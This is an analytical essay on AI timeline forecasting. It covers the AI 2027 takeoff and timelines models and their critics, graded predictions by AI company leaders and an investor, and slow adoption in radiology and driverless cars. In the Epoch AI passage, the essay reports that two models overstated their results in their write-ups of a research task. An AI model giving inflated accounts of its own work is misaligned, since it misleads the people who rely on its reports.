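AI companies already use AI to write code. Better AI writes more of it, so researchers can test more ideas, and the ideas that work make the next AI better still. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gives the scenario's case that AI could fully automate coding by 2026 or early 2027, and that AGI could follow within months or a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar argument in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought it strikingly plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's work by 2027, and that automated researchers could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

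In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) tried to estimate how much AI could speed up its own development. They started from a superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task as well as the best engineer at an AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. They listed three further milestones and guessed how long human researchers would need to get from each to the next without AI help or extra computing power. They also guessed how many times faster AI would make research at each milestone.

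| Milestone | Research speed-up | Human-only time to the next milestone | Date, if the first comes in March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence in every field | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

If the speed-up rises from 25-fold to 250-fold, growing by the same percentage with each human-year of research completed, 19 years of human research takes about three and a half months, close to the four months in the table. Kokotajlo and Lifland fit a total of about 118 years of human research into 13 months. Their guesses are extremely uncertain, and their 80% range for the 95-year figure runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

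The main objection, made in the LessWrong post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, is that bottlenecks would limit how much AI can speed up its own development. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a job that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole job can get. If coding takes half of a research team's time, an AI that did the coding instantly would only double the team's pace, because the team would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. Instant coding alone would produce a fivefold speed-up only if coding took up 80% of the team's time.

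Kokotajlo and Lifland had allowed for this by assuming that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast. They also counted some gains beyond coding, such as concentrating on the most promising projects. Their later milestones have no human bottleneck, because a superhuman AI researcher, as they define it, can do everything the human researchers do. But even that AI would have to wait for experiments to run, and in the forecast it has no extra computers to run them on.

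### How the April 2025 model reached its date

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive. An AI meets their definition if a company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies for every human engineer, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

They used two methods, and the simpler one extends METR's time horizon. It starts from 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025 and doubles every four and a half months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's tasks, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would do. Lifland put a 45% chance on steady doubling and 45% on a curve where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, with the rest on a slowdown. These are the dates that the two thresholds and the two curves imply before any other adjustment:

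| Horizon needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| Ten years | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The choice of threshold moves the date by more than two years if the doubling time stays constant, but by only eight months if each doubling takes less time than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they release. They also accounted for AI speeding up research along the way, which brought the date forward on every curve. Both forecasters got a median of 2027.

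The method they preferred starts from RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research problems. They guessed when AI would match the best people on it, then listed the differences between that test and an engineer's real work, and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 rate each would take to overcome. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the project, made its own estimates. These are the medians, in months:

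| Gap between the test and real work | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Larger and more complex code | 3 | 11 |
| No ready-made tests to check the work | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 74.6 |

After allowing for AI's help with the research, this method gave medians of 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. All three then added one or two years in their overall forecasts to account for politics, the economy and anything else the model left out.

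### The critics and the replies

The most detailed criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. It showed that the curve with shrinking doubling times reaches an infinite time horizon on a date that doesn't depend on how capable AI is now. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total, so the curve goes to infinity around the end of 2028 whether the starting horizon is 15 minutes or one second. A Reddit user tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035.

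This is a serious flaw because the case for the model was that it rested on METR's measurements, and on this curve the measured horizon barely affects the date. The doubling time and the 10% affect it far more, and the 10% was a guess that the simulation treated as certain.

titotal also ran the feedback formula backwards to see what it implied about the past. It implied that research in 2025 was going 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were adding between 3% and 30%. In the simulation, AI's help with research was worth about four years: without it, Lifland's median under the preferred method came four years later. And although the write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, the simulation did not use it, because the forecasters had entered their own dates.

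Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, thanked titotal with a $500 reward and agreed to correct several mistakes. He defended using judgement where there was no data, called the model the best available, and challenged others to produce a better one. He first wrote that the criticisms would not move his median much, but later added that they might. By July 2025 he had moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. In December, Lifland and Jurkovic reported a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up its own development before it became a superhuman coder. In their example, the speed-up at the halfway point should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. The bug had made their median about nine months too early.

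The defence has some merit, since steady doubling is also an assumption, and leaving out the feedback assumes that its effect is zero. But an explicit model should be trusted for its ties to data, and the parts of this one that most influenced the date were guesses. titotal drew six curves that could each be defended as a fit to METR's data, and their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from 2026 to never.

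FutureSearch accepted the method but disputed the sizes of the gaps. Schwarz explains in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that the biggest disagreement was over work with no ready-made tests. Developers train coding models mostly on problems that a computer can mark. Schwarz doubts that a company could teach an AI to do a task that takes a person six months in much less than six months, because people would need about that long to produce or check the examples. FutureSearch also expected the price of running a model to fall about tenfold a year, while the other forecasters had assumed fiftyfold.

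*Comments on AI 2027* raises a broader problem with lists of gaps. People are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they tend to discover new gaps once the known ones have closed. One commenter partly conceded this, recalling that people once thought solving chess would require general intelligence. FutureSearch allows 14.7 months for anything overlooked, but nobody has a good way to estimate that number.

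### How the scenario has scored

*AI 2027* made specific predictions for 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded them in February 2026. Their headline of about 65% of the predicted pace combines very different results:

| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, rises from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI: about $20 billion |
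| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI: October |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| AI's speed-up of AI research grows from its level at the start of the scenario | At the end of 2025, about the level they had first assumed for the start |

The benchmark score rose by 2.5 points, about a fifth of the predicted 13. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, put the scenario only weeks ahead of reality, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 82% in late September. But the model reached that score by making many attempts at each problem and choosing among them. A commenter calculated that even on this basis progress was a third slower than predicted, and the best score at the end of the year was still only 80.9%.

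The accuracy of AI 2027's time-horizon forecast depends on whether it is judged by the simulation or the published graph. METR's 80% horizon grew at 104% of the pace in the simulation, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph. titotal found that the graph did not come from the simulation. Its caption gave each doubling as 15% easier than the last, where the simulation used 10%, and it showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a horizon of 30 minutes when METR had measured 15. It also left out the two oldest models, which fitted the curve badly. Lifland said the graph was meant only to give a rough sense of the model and later agreed that it misrepresented the model. Readers had seen only the graph, so 66% is the fairer measure of the forecast they were given.

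The low score for research speed-up matters most because the feedback argument depends on that speed-up. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that they overestimated how much AI was helping research in early 2025. They therefore started the feedback loop with too large a speed-up.

In summer 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase reflects that year's rapid improvement in coding models, but some comes from dropping the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the SWE-bench miss, and for computing power in late 2025. Their worst remaining error was on public concern about AI, which hardly rose in the survey they had chosen. They also judged the scenario's account of mid-2026 mostly wrong, because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort.

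Kokotajlo uses the grade to calculate a new date for the automation of coding. The scenario puts it at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace it would take 28 months, until the middle of 2027, and at 60% it would take until early 2028. This assumes that the pace of the quiet early part will continue in the later part, when AI does most of the work. One commenter on the October post doubted the scenario but expected nothing very different before 2027, so a good grade on 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence about who is right.

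Some events did resemble the scenario. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which gained dangerous hacking abilities as a side effect of learning to code. Anthropic withheld it from the public, much as a fictional company does with its model in the scenario. FutureSearch called the parallels unnerving but moved its median by only one year, from 2032 to 2031. The small shift is sensible because the parallels are better evidence of how companies and governments will behave than of how fast research will go.

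### The authors' dates since 2021

In January 2026, AI Futures Project published the history of both main authors' median forecasts for AGI. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced in April.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
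| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

The newspapers that confused the mode with the median reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his date by seven years, from 2027 to 2034. Several took the later date from the project's website, which then used Lifland's estimates. Kokotajlo's median had actually moved by about two and a half years since April 2025, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

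In December 2022 Kokotajlo expected AGI in about four and a half years, and in January 2026 he expected it in about five. A sceptic would predict this pattern, in which the forecast date recedes about as fast as time passes. Over a longer period, however, his expected wait became shorter. In 2021 his median was eight years away, and by August 2026 it was less than two and a half years away, because the date was almost the same as in 2021. Lifland's median moved from 2060 to the early 2030s over five years, which shortened his expected wait by about 30 years.

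Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later four times in a row. If a forecaster uses evidence well, the direction of the next revision should be unpredictable, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster is adjusting too slowly. But four revisions are too few to show much, and the next one moved the median earlier.

A more worrying problem is how much the dates depend on remodelling. In *AI Futures Model*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) moved the date for full coding automation three to five years later and wrote that better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence. Most of the change came from expecting less help from AI before coding was fully automated. The date moved 18 months earlier in April 2026, and that change was also partly a matter of judgement. METR's time-horizon trend had sped up, and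 Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also cut the horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that cut alone accounts for about six of the 18 months.

These revisions look honest, since the forecasters publish their reasons and correct their own errors in public. But even honest forecasters can keep pushing a date back if they are free to adjust the threshold each time, so their forecasts should be checked against numbers they wrote down in advance. For the end of 2026, the scenario has the leading company earning $55 billion a year, and a central run of its model has an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks. Revenue is on course, since OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion a year in July, which means at least one of them was earning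 $50 billion or more. The time horizon is probably far behind. METR's last measurement at 80% was 3.1 hours in May, and reaching three weeks by December would take more than five doublings in seven months.

The probabilities can also be checked as their dates pass. In mid-2025 Lifland's revised model gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the 2026 forecasts, gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. If it has not arrived by 2030, and the authors again put their medians four or five years ahead, the sceptics will have a much stronger case than they do now.

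### The uplift model

The August 2026 update mainly uses coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so Lifland and colleagues track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months.

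The result depends heavily on two numbers that nobody has measured well:

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 8 months | 4.2 | 34 months | June 2029 |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 6.6 | 53 months | January 2031 |

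The first row uses the most favourable evidence, surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. But according to a footnote in the update by AI Futures Project (2026), the 1.25 is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Kokotajlo also thinks the staff probably overestimate their gains. The uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range in METR's trial of coding tools, and METR thinks that trial understated the benefit. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the safety group Redwood Research, forecast that AI would speed up research engineering by about 2 in early 2027, close to Kokotajlo's figure.

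Even the slowest row gives a date about four years away, and raising the uplift threshold from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months. This stability is the model's main strength compared with time horizons, where the threshold could be a month or ten years.

A reader's comment on the post pointed out a different weakness in the threshold, which is that a large uplift does not show that AI can work without people. If AI did 95% of a company's coding instantly and people did the other 5% at their usual speed, uplift would be 20. But if that 5% were indispensable, the company would still need its engineers and so would not have an Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. That is plausible, but a steady rise in uplift cannot confirm it, because uplift would rise in the same way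 even if AI could never do the last few tasks.

Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating uplift, time horizons and the leading company's revenue gave nearly the same date. The agreement is some evidence, but the same people chose the estimates for all three, and they concede that they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own estimates. The forecasters' medians are still about as many years apart as before. When a reader pointed this out, Lifland called it somewhat concerning.

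### Has AI started to speed up AI research?

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI makes progress in AI software 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. METR's finding that AI abilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before fits the scenario, though more computing power could explain part of the gain. However, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and Google credited its latest model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

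The company's tone had changed by the end of November. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have had newer results in mind, but the October statement deserves more weight because it rests on an internal index and a count of code changes. The October statement is also what one would expect from Amdahl's law. Writing code is only part of the work, so a company can automate most of its coding while its progress still depends on experiments and on people deciding which ones to run.

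Epoch AI tested whether models can also come up with the ideas. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and gave each thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method and still did not fully solve the task.

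This was a single problem attempted on a small budget, and an AI company could run thousands of attempts. It is still direct evidence about Aschenbrenner's claim that AI could do a researcher's work by 2027, which has a year left to come true. It is weaker evidence about the Automated Coder, which only has to carry out other people's ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland had allowed for a gap between coding and research ability, giving a 30% chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would be a scientific problem that takes human researchers years.

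As contrary evidence, Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Those tests covered only questions with checkable answers, and P-Zero had not published them when Halstead wrote. Epoch AI's problem also had a checkable answer, but the models had to work out for themselves how to reach it over many experiments, which is much closer to what the scenario requires of AI in 2027.

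## Dates given by AI company leaders and investors

The AI Futures Project publishes its reasoning and announces changes to its forecast dates. Company leaders usually name a date in an interview or short post, with much less explanation. The belief that AI is about to advance helps them attract money and staff, much as it helped Japan's planners win a budget, but they also see new models months before outsiders do.

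### Seven claims since 2024

In April 2024 Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person "probably around the end of next year". Marcus quoted the guess in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* and offered to bet against it. An investor, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million, but Musk did not respond.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his personal blog in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies" (Altman, 2025). In June, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that he expected 2026 to bring systems that could "figure out novel insights".

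Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025 that he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI is smarter than any one person | Around the end of 2025 | Missed |
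| Altman, January 2025 | The first agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Missed for most companies, partly true in software |
| Altman, February 2025 | People will mostly spend their time as they did in 2024 | End of 2025 | True on time |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may be writing essentially all code | March 2026 | Perhaps true at Anthropic, false elsewhere |
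| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can work out novel insights will probably arrive | End of 2026 | True on time |
| Musk, August 2026 | AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | Open |

Musk's 2024 claim is the clearest miss. There is no agreed test for "smarter than any one human", but in late 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks, and many people complete projects that take months. Musk had argued from the supply of AI hardware, which he thought was growing tenfold every nine months or faster. At that rate it would have grown more than a hundredfold by his deadline, but he did not say how much hardware AI would need to match a person, so the trend alone could not give a date.

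Whether Altman was right that AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 depends on which companies count. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, gave filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms as examples of what agents would do. A year later, Newport treated the forecast as a failure in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* But programmers did start handing real work to agents that year, and Altman wrote in June that agents had arrived and that writing code would "never be the same". Because his forecast said only that this "may" happen, no outcome could strictly prove it wrong.

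The easier of the two successful forecasts was that daily life would change little within a year. Almost anyone could have predicted this, although a leader interested only in hype would have had no reason to say so. The forecast about novel insights was harder, and graders could still dispute it in October 2026 because specialists disagreed about how significant AI's discoveries were. The evidence from mathematics is clearer. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October, and in November Understanding AI reported the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had found with Claude.

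### Whose code Amodei meant

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. The press took him to mean everyone's, and Fortune (2025) reported that AI would write 90% "of all the code produced". A photo caption with the story also dropped his "may" and stated that AI would write all code within a year. In the same answer, Amodei had said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make design decisions, and that AI would make them more productive in the meantime.

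About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tried the more charitable reading, that he meant Anthropic alone. The answer still depended on what counts as code:

| What counts | Share written by AI | When |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Anthropic's engineers merged into shared projects | About 50% | October 2025 |
| The same, on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | October 2025 |
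| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run only once | Nearer 90% than 50% | October 2025 |
| Code at most other businesses | 20% to 40% | January 2026 |
| Code at Anthropic, according to an employee | "Pretty much 100%" | January 2026 |

The figure for other businesses comes from Fortune (2026), which judged the forecast largely true of Anthropic but wrong for code overall. The article gave Amodei's deadline as six to nine months, but he had said three to six. Earlier press summaries had overstated his claim, while this error made it easier to meet.

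Boris Cherny, who leads development of Anthropic's coding tool, gave the last figure in the table in a post on X that appears in another Fortune article (2026). If Cherny was right, Amodei missed his six-month forecast by about four months, but his hedged twelve-month forecast came true at Anthropic on time. However, Cherny works on the product and did not explain how he measured the share. A few months earlier, another Anthropic employee publicly put the share at 90%, which Redwood Research considers false.

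Redwood Research interprets Amodei's "three to six months" as about a 65% chance of success within six months. If the forecast is judged by merged code, that probability gets a Brier score of 0.42, worse than a coin flip. The article's author, who had predicted that Amodei would miss, estimates gaining a little over one bit of credit, which means the author gave the outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei did. A single forecast is too little evidence to rank the two forecasters.

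Reaching 90% would have sped engineers up by less than tenfold, because people write more low-value code when code is easy to produce. Redwood Research guesses that the speedup would be less than twofold. One reader thought this too pessimistic and would have been surprised by anything below fourfold, since engineers at good companies are responsible for the quality of the code they merge.

In January 2026 Amodei similarly forecast that AI might handle most or all of software engineering within six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest. The forecast looks likely to fail for the industry as a whole, because people were still involved in most of Google's code changes in October.

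### Two readings of the record

Marcus argues that leaders push their dates back without admitting that the old ones failed. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) wrote in September 2026 that Musk had quietly moved his date from 2025 to 2027. Musk announced the first deadline about 21 months ahead and the second 16 months ahead. Three weeks after the second claim, Mehta (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* that Musk now expected AI to beat people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028. The later date is fair if "all fields" includes physical work, but Musk does not explain in any of these statements what went wrong with the 2025 forecast.

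Altman's record contains a better example than the old remark Marcus chose, about GPT-5 having a PhD's abilities. In an interview around the start of September 2026, Altman said that a year earlier he had not thought the world was on a short-term path to superintelligence. But in June 2025 he wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". The two statements seem inconsistent unless "close" meant a much longer time than most readers would assume.

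Amodei gave a poor account of how his forecast turned out. In autumn 2025 he said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when his interviewer repeated the figure, he said it held on many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood Research thinks a careful listener could have worked out roughly the right answer, but criticizes him for not clearly correcting his first statement, which journalists then repeated.

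Todd compares leaders with other forecasters instead of with their own deadlines. He finds that leaders, unlike the expert panels, were mostly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026, but only slightly. He writes that anyone who assumed that things promised in six months would take six to 18 months would "have done pretty well".

If Cherny's account is right, Amodei's coding claim fits this rule, since it came true at Anthropic after about ten months. But the rule is much less useful for long forecasts. In the March 2025 talk, Amodei was 70% or 80% confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields, and do any remote work, within two, three or "maybe four" years. If that could also take up to three times as long, it could happen anywhere between 2027 and 2037. Under the same rule, Musk's first claim could come true as late as mid-2029.

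Todd's comparison also covers a period when AI progress sped up. People who always predict rapid progress look good in such a period, whether or not they have special knowledge. A longer record would show whether leaders can also predict a slowdown, which none of the claims in the table required them to do.

Marcus's own record needs the same caution. In an article on his 2026 predictions, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Several were predictions that something would not happen, and these are usually right over a single year. Others were matters of opinion, such as whether many people would agree that bigger models now bring diminishing returns. He also dismissed Eric Schmidt's successful forecast about mathematics. He predicted no AGI in 2026 or 2027, and he looks likely to be right about 2026.

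AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Musk's 2025 claim, Altman's forecast about agents and Amodei's 90% forecast as missed. Only one of the site's five settled forecasts came true, and it did not come from a company leader. But the site collects "the loudest public predictions", so it selects for overconfidence and would leave out a remark such as Altman's about daily life.

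### Incentives and inside knowledge

It is a mistake to treat a leader's optimism as evidence against short timelines. The incentive to attract investors can make that optimism weaker evidence for short timelines, but it cannot turn it into evidence against them. Suppose a leader would say "AGI is two years away" 90% of the time if they knew it was true, and 60% of the time if they knew AGI was further off. Hearing the claim should multiply a listener's odds by 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), which would raise a 20% chance of AGI within two years to about 27%. If leaders would make the claim whatever they knew, the chance should stay at 20%.

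By the same reasoning, statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. Google gained nothing by reporting in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, so its report is stronger evidence than an equally confident claim of a speed-up would have been.

Leaders also have some incentives not to exaggerate. Anthropic gains from the impression that AI is advancing fast, but Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's plans for limiting catastrophic risk depend on people trusting what it says about its models. According to a post that Marcus quotes, OpenAI has agreed to buy $750 billion of computing power through 2030. A company that signs such contracts probably believes its own forecasts, but it may also have a reason to exaggerate them, because it then needs customers and investors to believe them too.

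Inside knowledge is most useful over short periods. A chief executive knows how the next model performs in tests and how much computing power the one after it will get, which helps a lot in predicting the next six months. It helps much less in predicting AGI several years away, which depends on obstacles that nobody has reached yet. Leaders' forecasts therefore deserve the most weight when they concern their own products in the near future. Even those can be wrong, as Amodei's was about code at his own company, though he could have asked for a count.

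Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, compares polls of its staff and of US adults taken that August. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly on how fast it would improve.

Staff may be right because they watch new models being trained. They may also be too hopeful, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company and to answer its survey, and because their pay often includes shares. The survey cannot separate these explanations. Most of Amodei's employees expect something similar to what he predicts, which suggests that he believes what he says, but he and they could all be wrong.

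### An investor's graded predictions

Investors have similar motives. Benaich (2026) writes in *State of AI Report 2026* that he has invested in AI companies since 2013. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review of the 2025 edition, notes that he acknowledges unspecified conflicts of interest. Unlike most leaders, he publishes about ten predictions a year and grades them the next year against their original wording.

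Benaich has graded 69 predictions since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses (State of AI Report, 2026). That is 48% correct, or 57% if partial successes count as half. He says most of the predictions concerned unlikely events, which would make 48% impressive. But he gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check whether he expected to be right more often.

Benaich's recent grading is strict, but some of his earlier grades were generous. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists every verdict with a reason. In 2021 he predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best accuracy, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Google's model reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, and he counted the prediction as a hit. He also counted a prediction that game-playing agents would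 surpass people as a hit, because two systems had made "progress in this direction". Regrading both as misses lowers the strict rate only to 45%.

Benaich attributes most of his misses to timing, which agrees with Todd's reading of company leaders. In 2018, for example, he predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. This had happened by 2022, but he still counts such cases as misses because he made each prediction for a single year.

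His wrong predictions don't all favour his investments. He expected spending on humanoid robots to trail off in 2025, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. In an analysis of his predictions up to 2024, investment was one of his two weakest subjects. He scored 38% on it, with half credit for partly correct predictions, compared with 75% on products and company behaviour. That is surprising for an investor, though the score rests on only four predictions. Many of the deals he predicted never closed, and his knowledge of the technology did not let him predict what buyers and governments would do.

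Benaich's rules require a named event, a threshold and a deadline. "AGI 2027", one of his nine open predictions, has only the deadline, because he does not define AGI. In another of the nine, he predicts that an autonomous AI team choosing its own agenda will beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. This prediction is much easier to check. If it comes true by October 2027 but AI still can't do most other jobs, Benaich will have to decide what he meant by AGI after seeing the result.

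## From what AI can do to what it changes

AI counts as transformative only if it changes the economy and society, so anyone forecasting when that will happen must estimate both when AI will be able to do a kind of work and how long people will take to use it for that work. Forecasters often leave out the second estimate, as some did with radiologists and driverless cars.

### Radiologists

In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would do better than radiologists. The New Republic quotes him adding that it might take ten, "but we've got plenty of radiologists already". By late 2026 the ten-year deadline had passed too.

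The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, according to figures cited by AI Forecast Ledger. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has expanded its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400. American radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), so hospitals evidently still want them.

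Hospitals did adopt AI. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a Mayo radiologist who helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. But saving time on one task has a limited effect on staffing. Suppose reading images takes half of a radiologist's day and AI halves the reading time. The radiologist can then handle a third more patients, so the hospital needs fewer radiologists only if patient numbers grow by less than a third.

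Demand for radiologists has grown. Radiologists interviewed for CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* attribute this to an ageing population and doctors' greater use of imaging. AI may also have added to the demand. 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, quotes Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, who thinks hospitals want more radiologists because each one can now read far more images.

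Radiologists also do much more than read images. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton's talk, found the argument compelling at the time. But a later book he co-wrote listed five roles that would remain for people, including choosing which image to take, using images during a procedure, and overruling the machine when the doctor has information it lacks. Gans reprints the list in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*.

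AI Forecast Ledger marks Hinton's forecast as missed because the number of radiologists grew. But the quoted forecast was about ability, and whether AI now reads images better than radiologists do is harder to judge. His advice to stop training radiologists was the larger mistake, because it assumed, without saying so, that a hospital with better software would need no radiologists. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton has since said he focused too narrowly on image analysis and was wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

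The advice could have done harm. The New Republic article is by a doctor who was in the third year of college when Hinton spoke in 2016 and in the second year of residency eight years later. On that timeline, students who followed the advice would otherwise be finishing their training about now, during a shortage. The doctor knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

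### Driverless cars

Ford announced in August 2016 that it would run driverless cars, with no steering wheel or pedals, in a taxi service in 2021. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened, and Ford closed its driverless car company, Argo AI, in 2022.

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. A forecaster who had said only that driverless taxis would exist by 2021 would have been right, while the forecasts that failed were about how many there would be.

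Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports that Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week. A million robotaxis each giving one ride a day would give 14 times as many. Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026, less than a hundredth of 1% of the miles Americans drive in a year.

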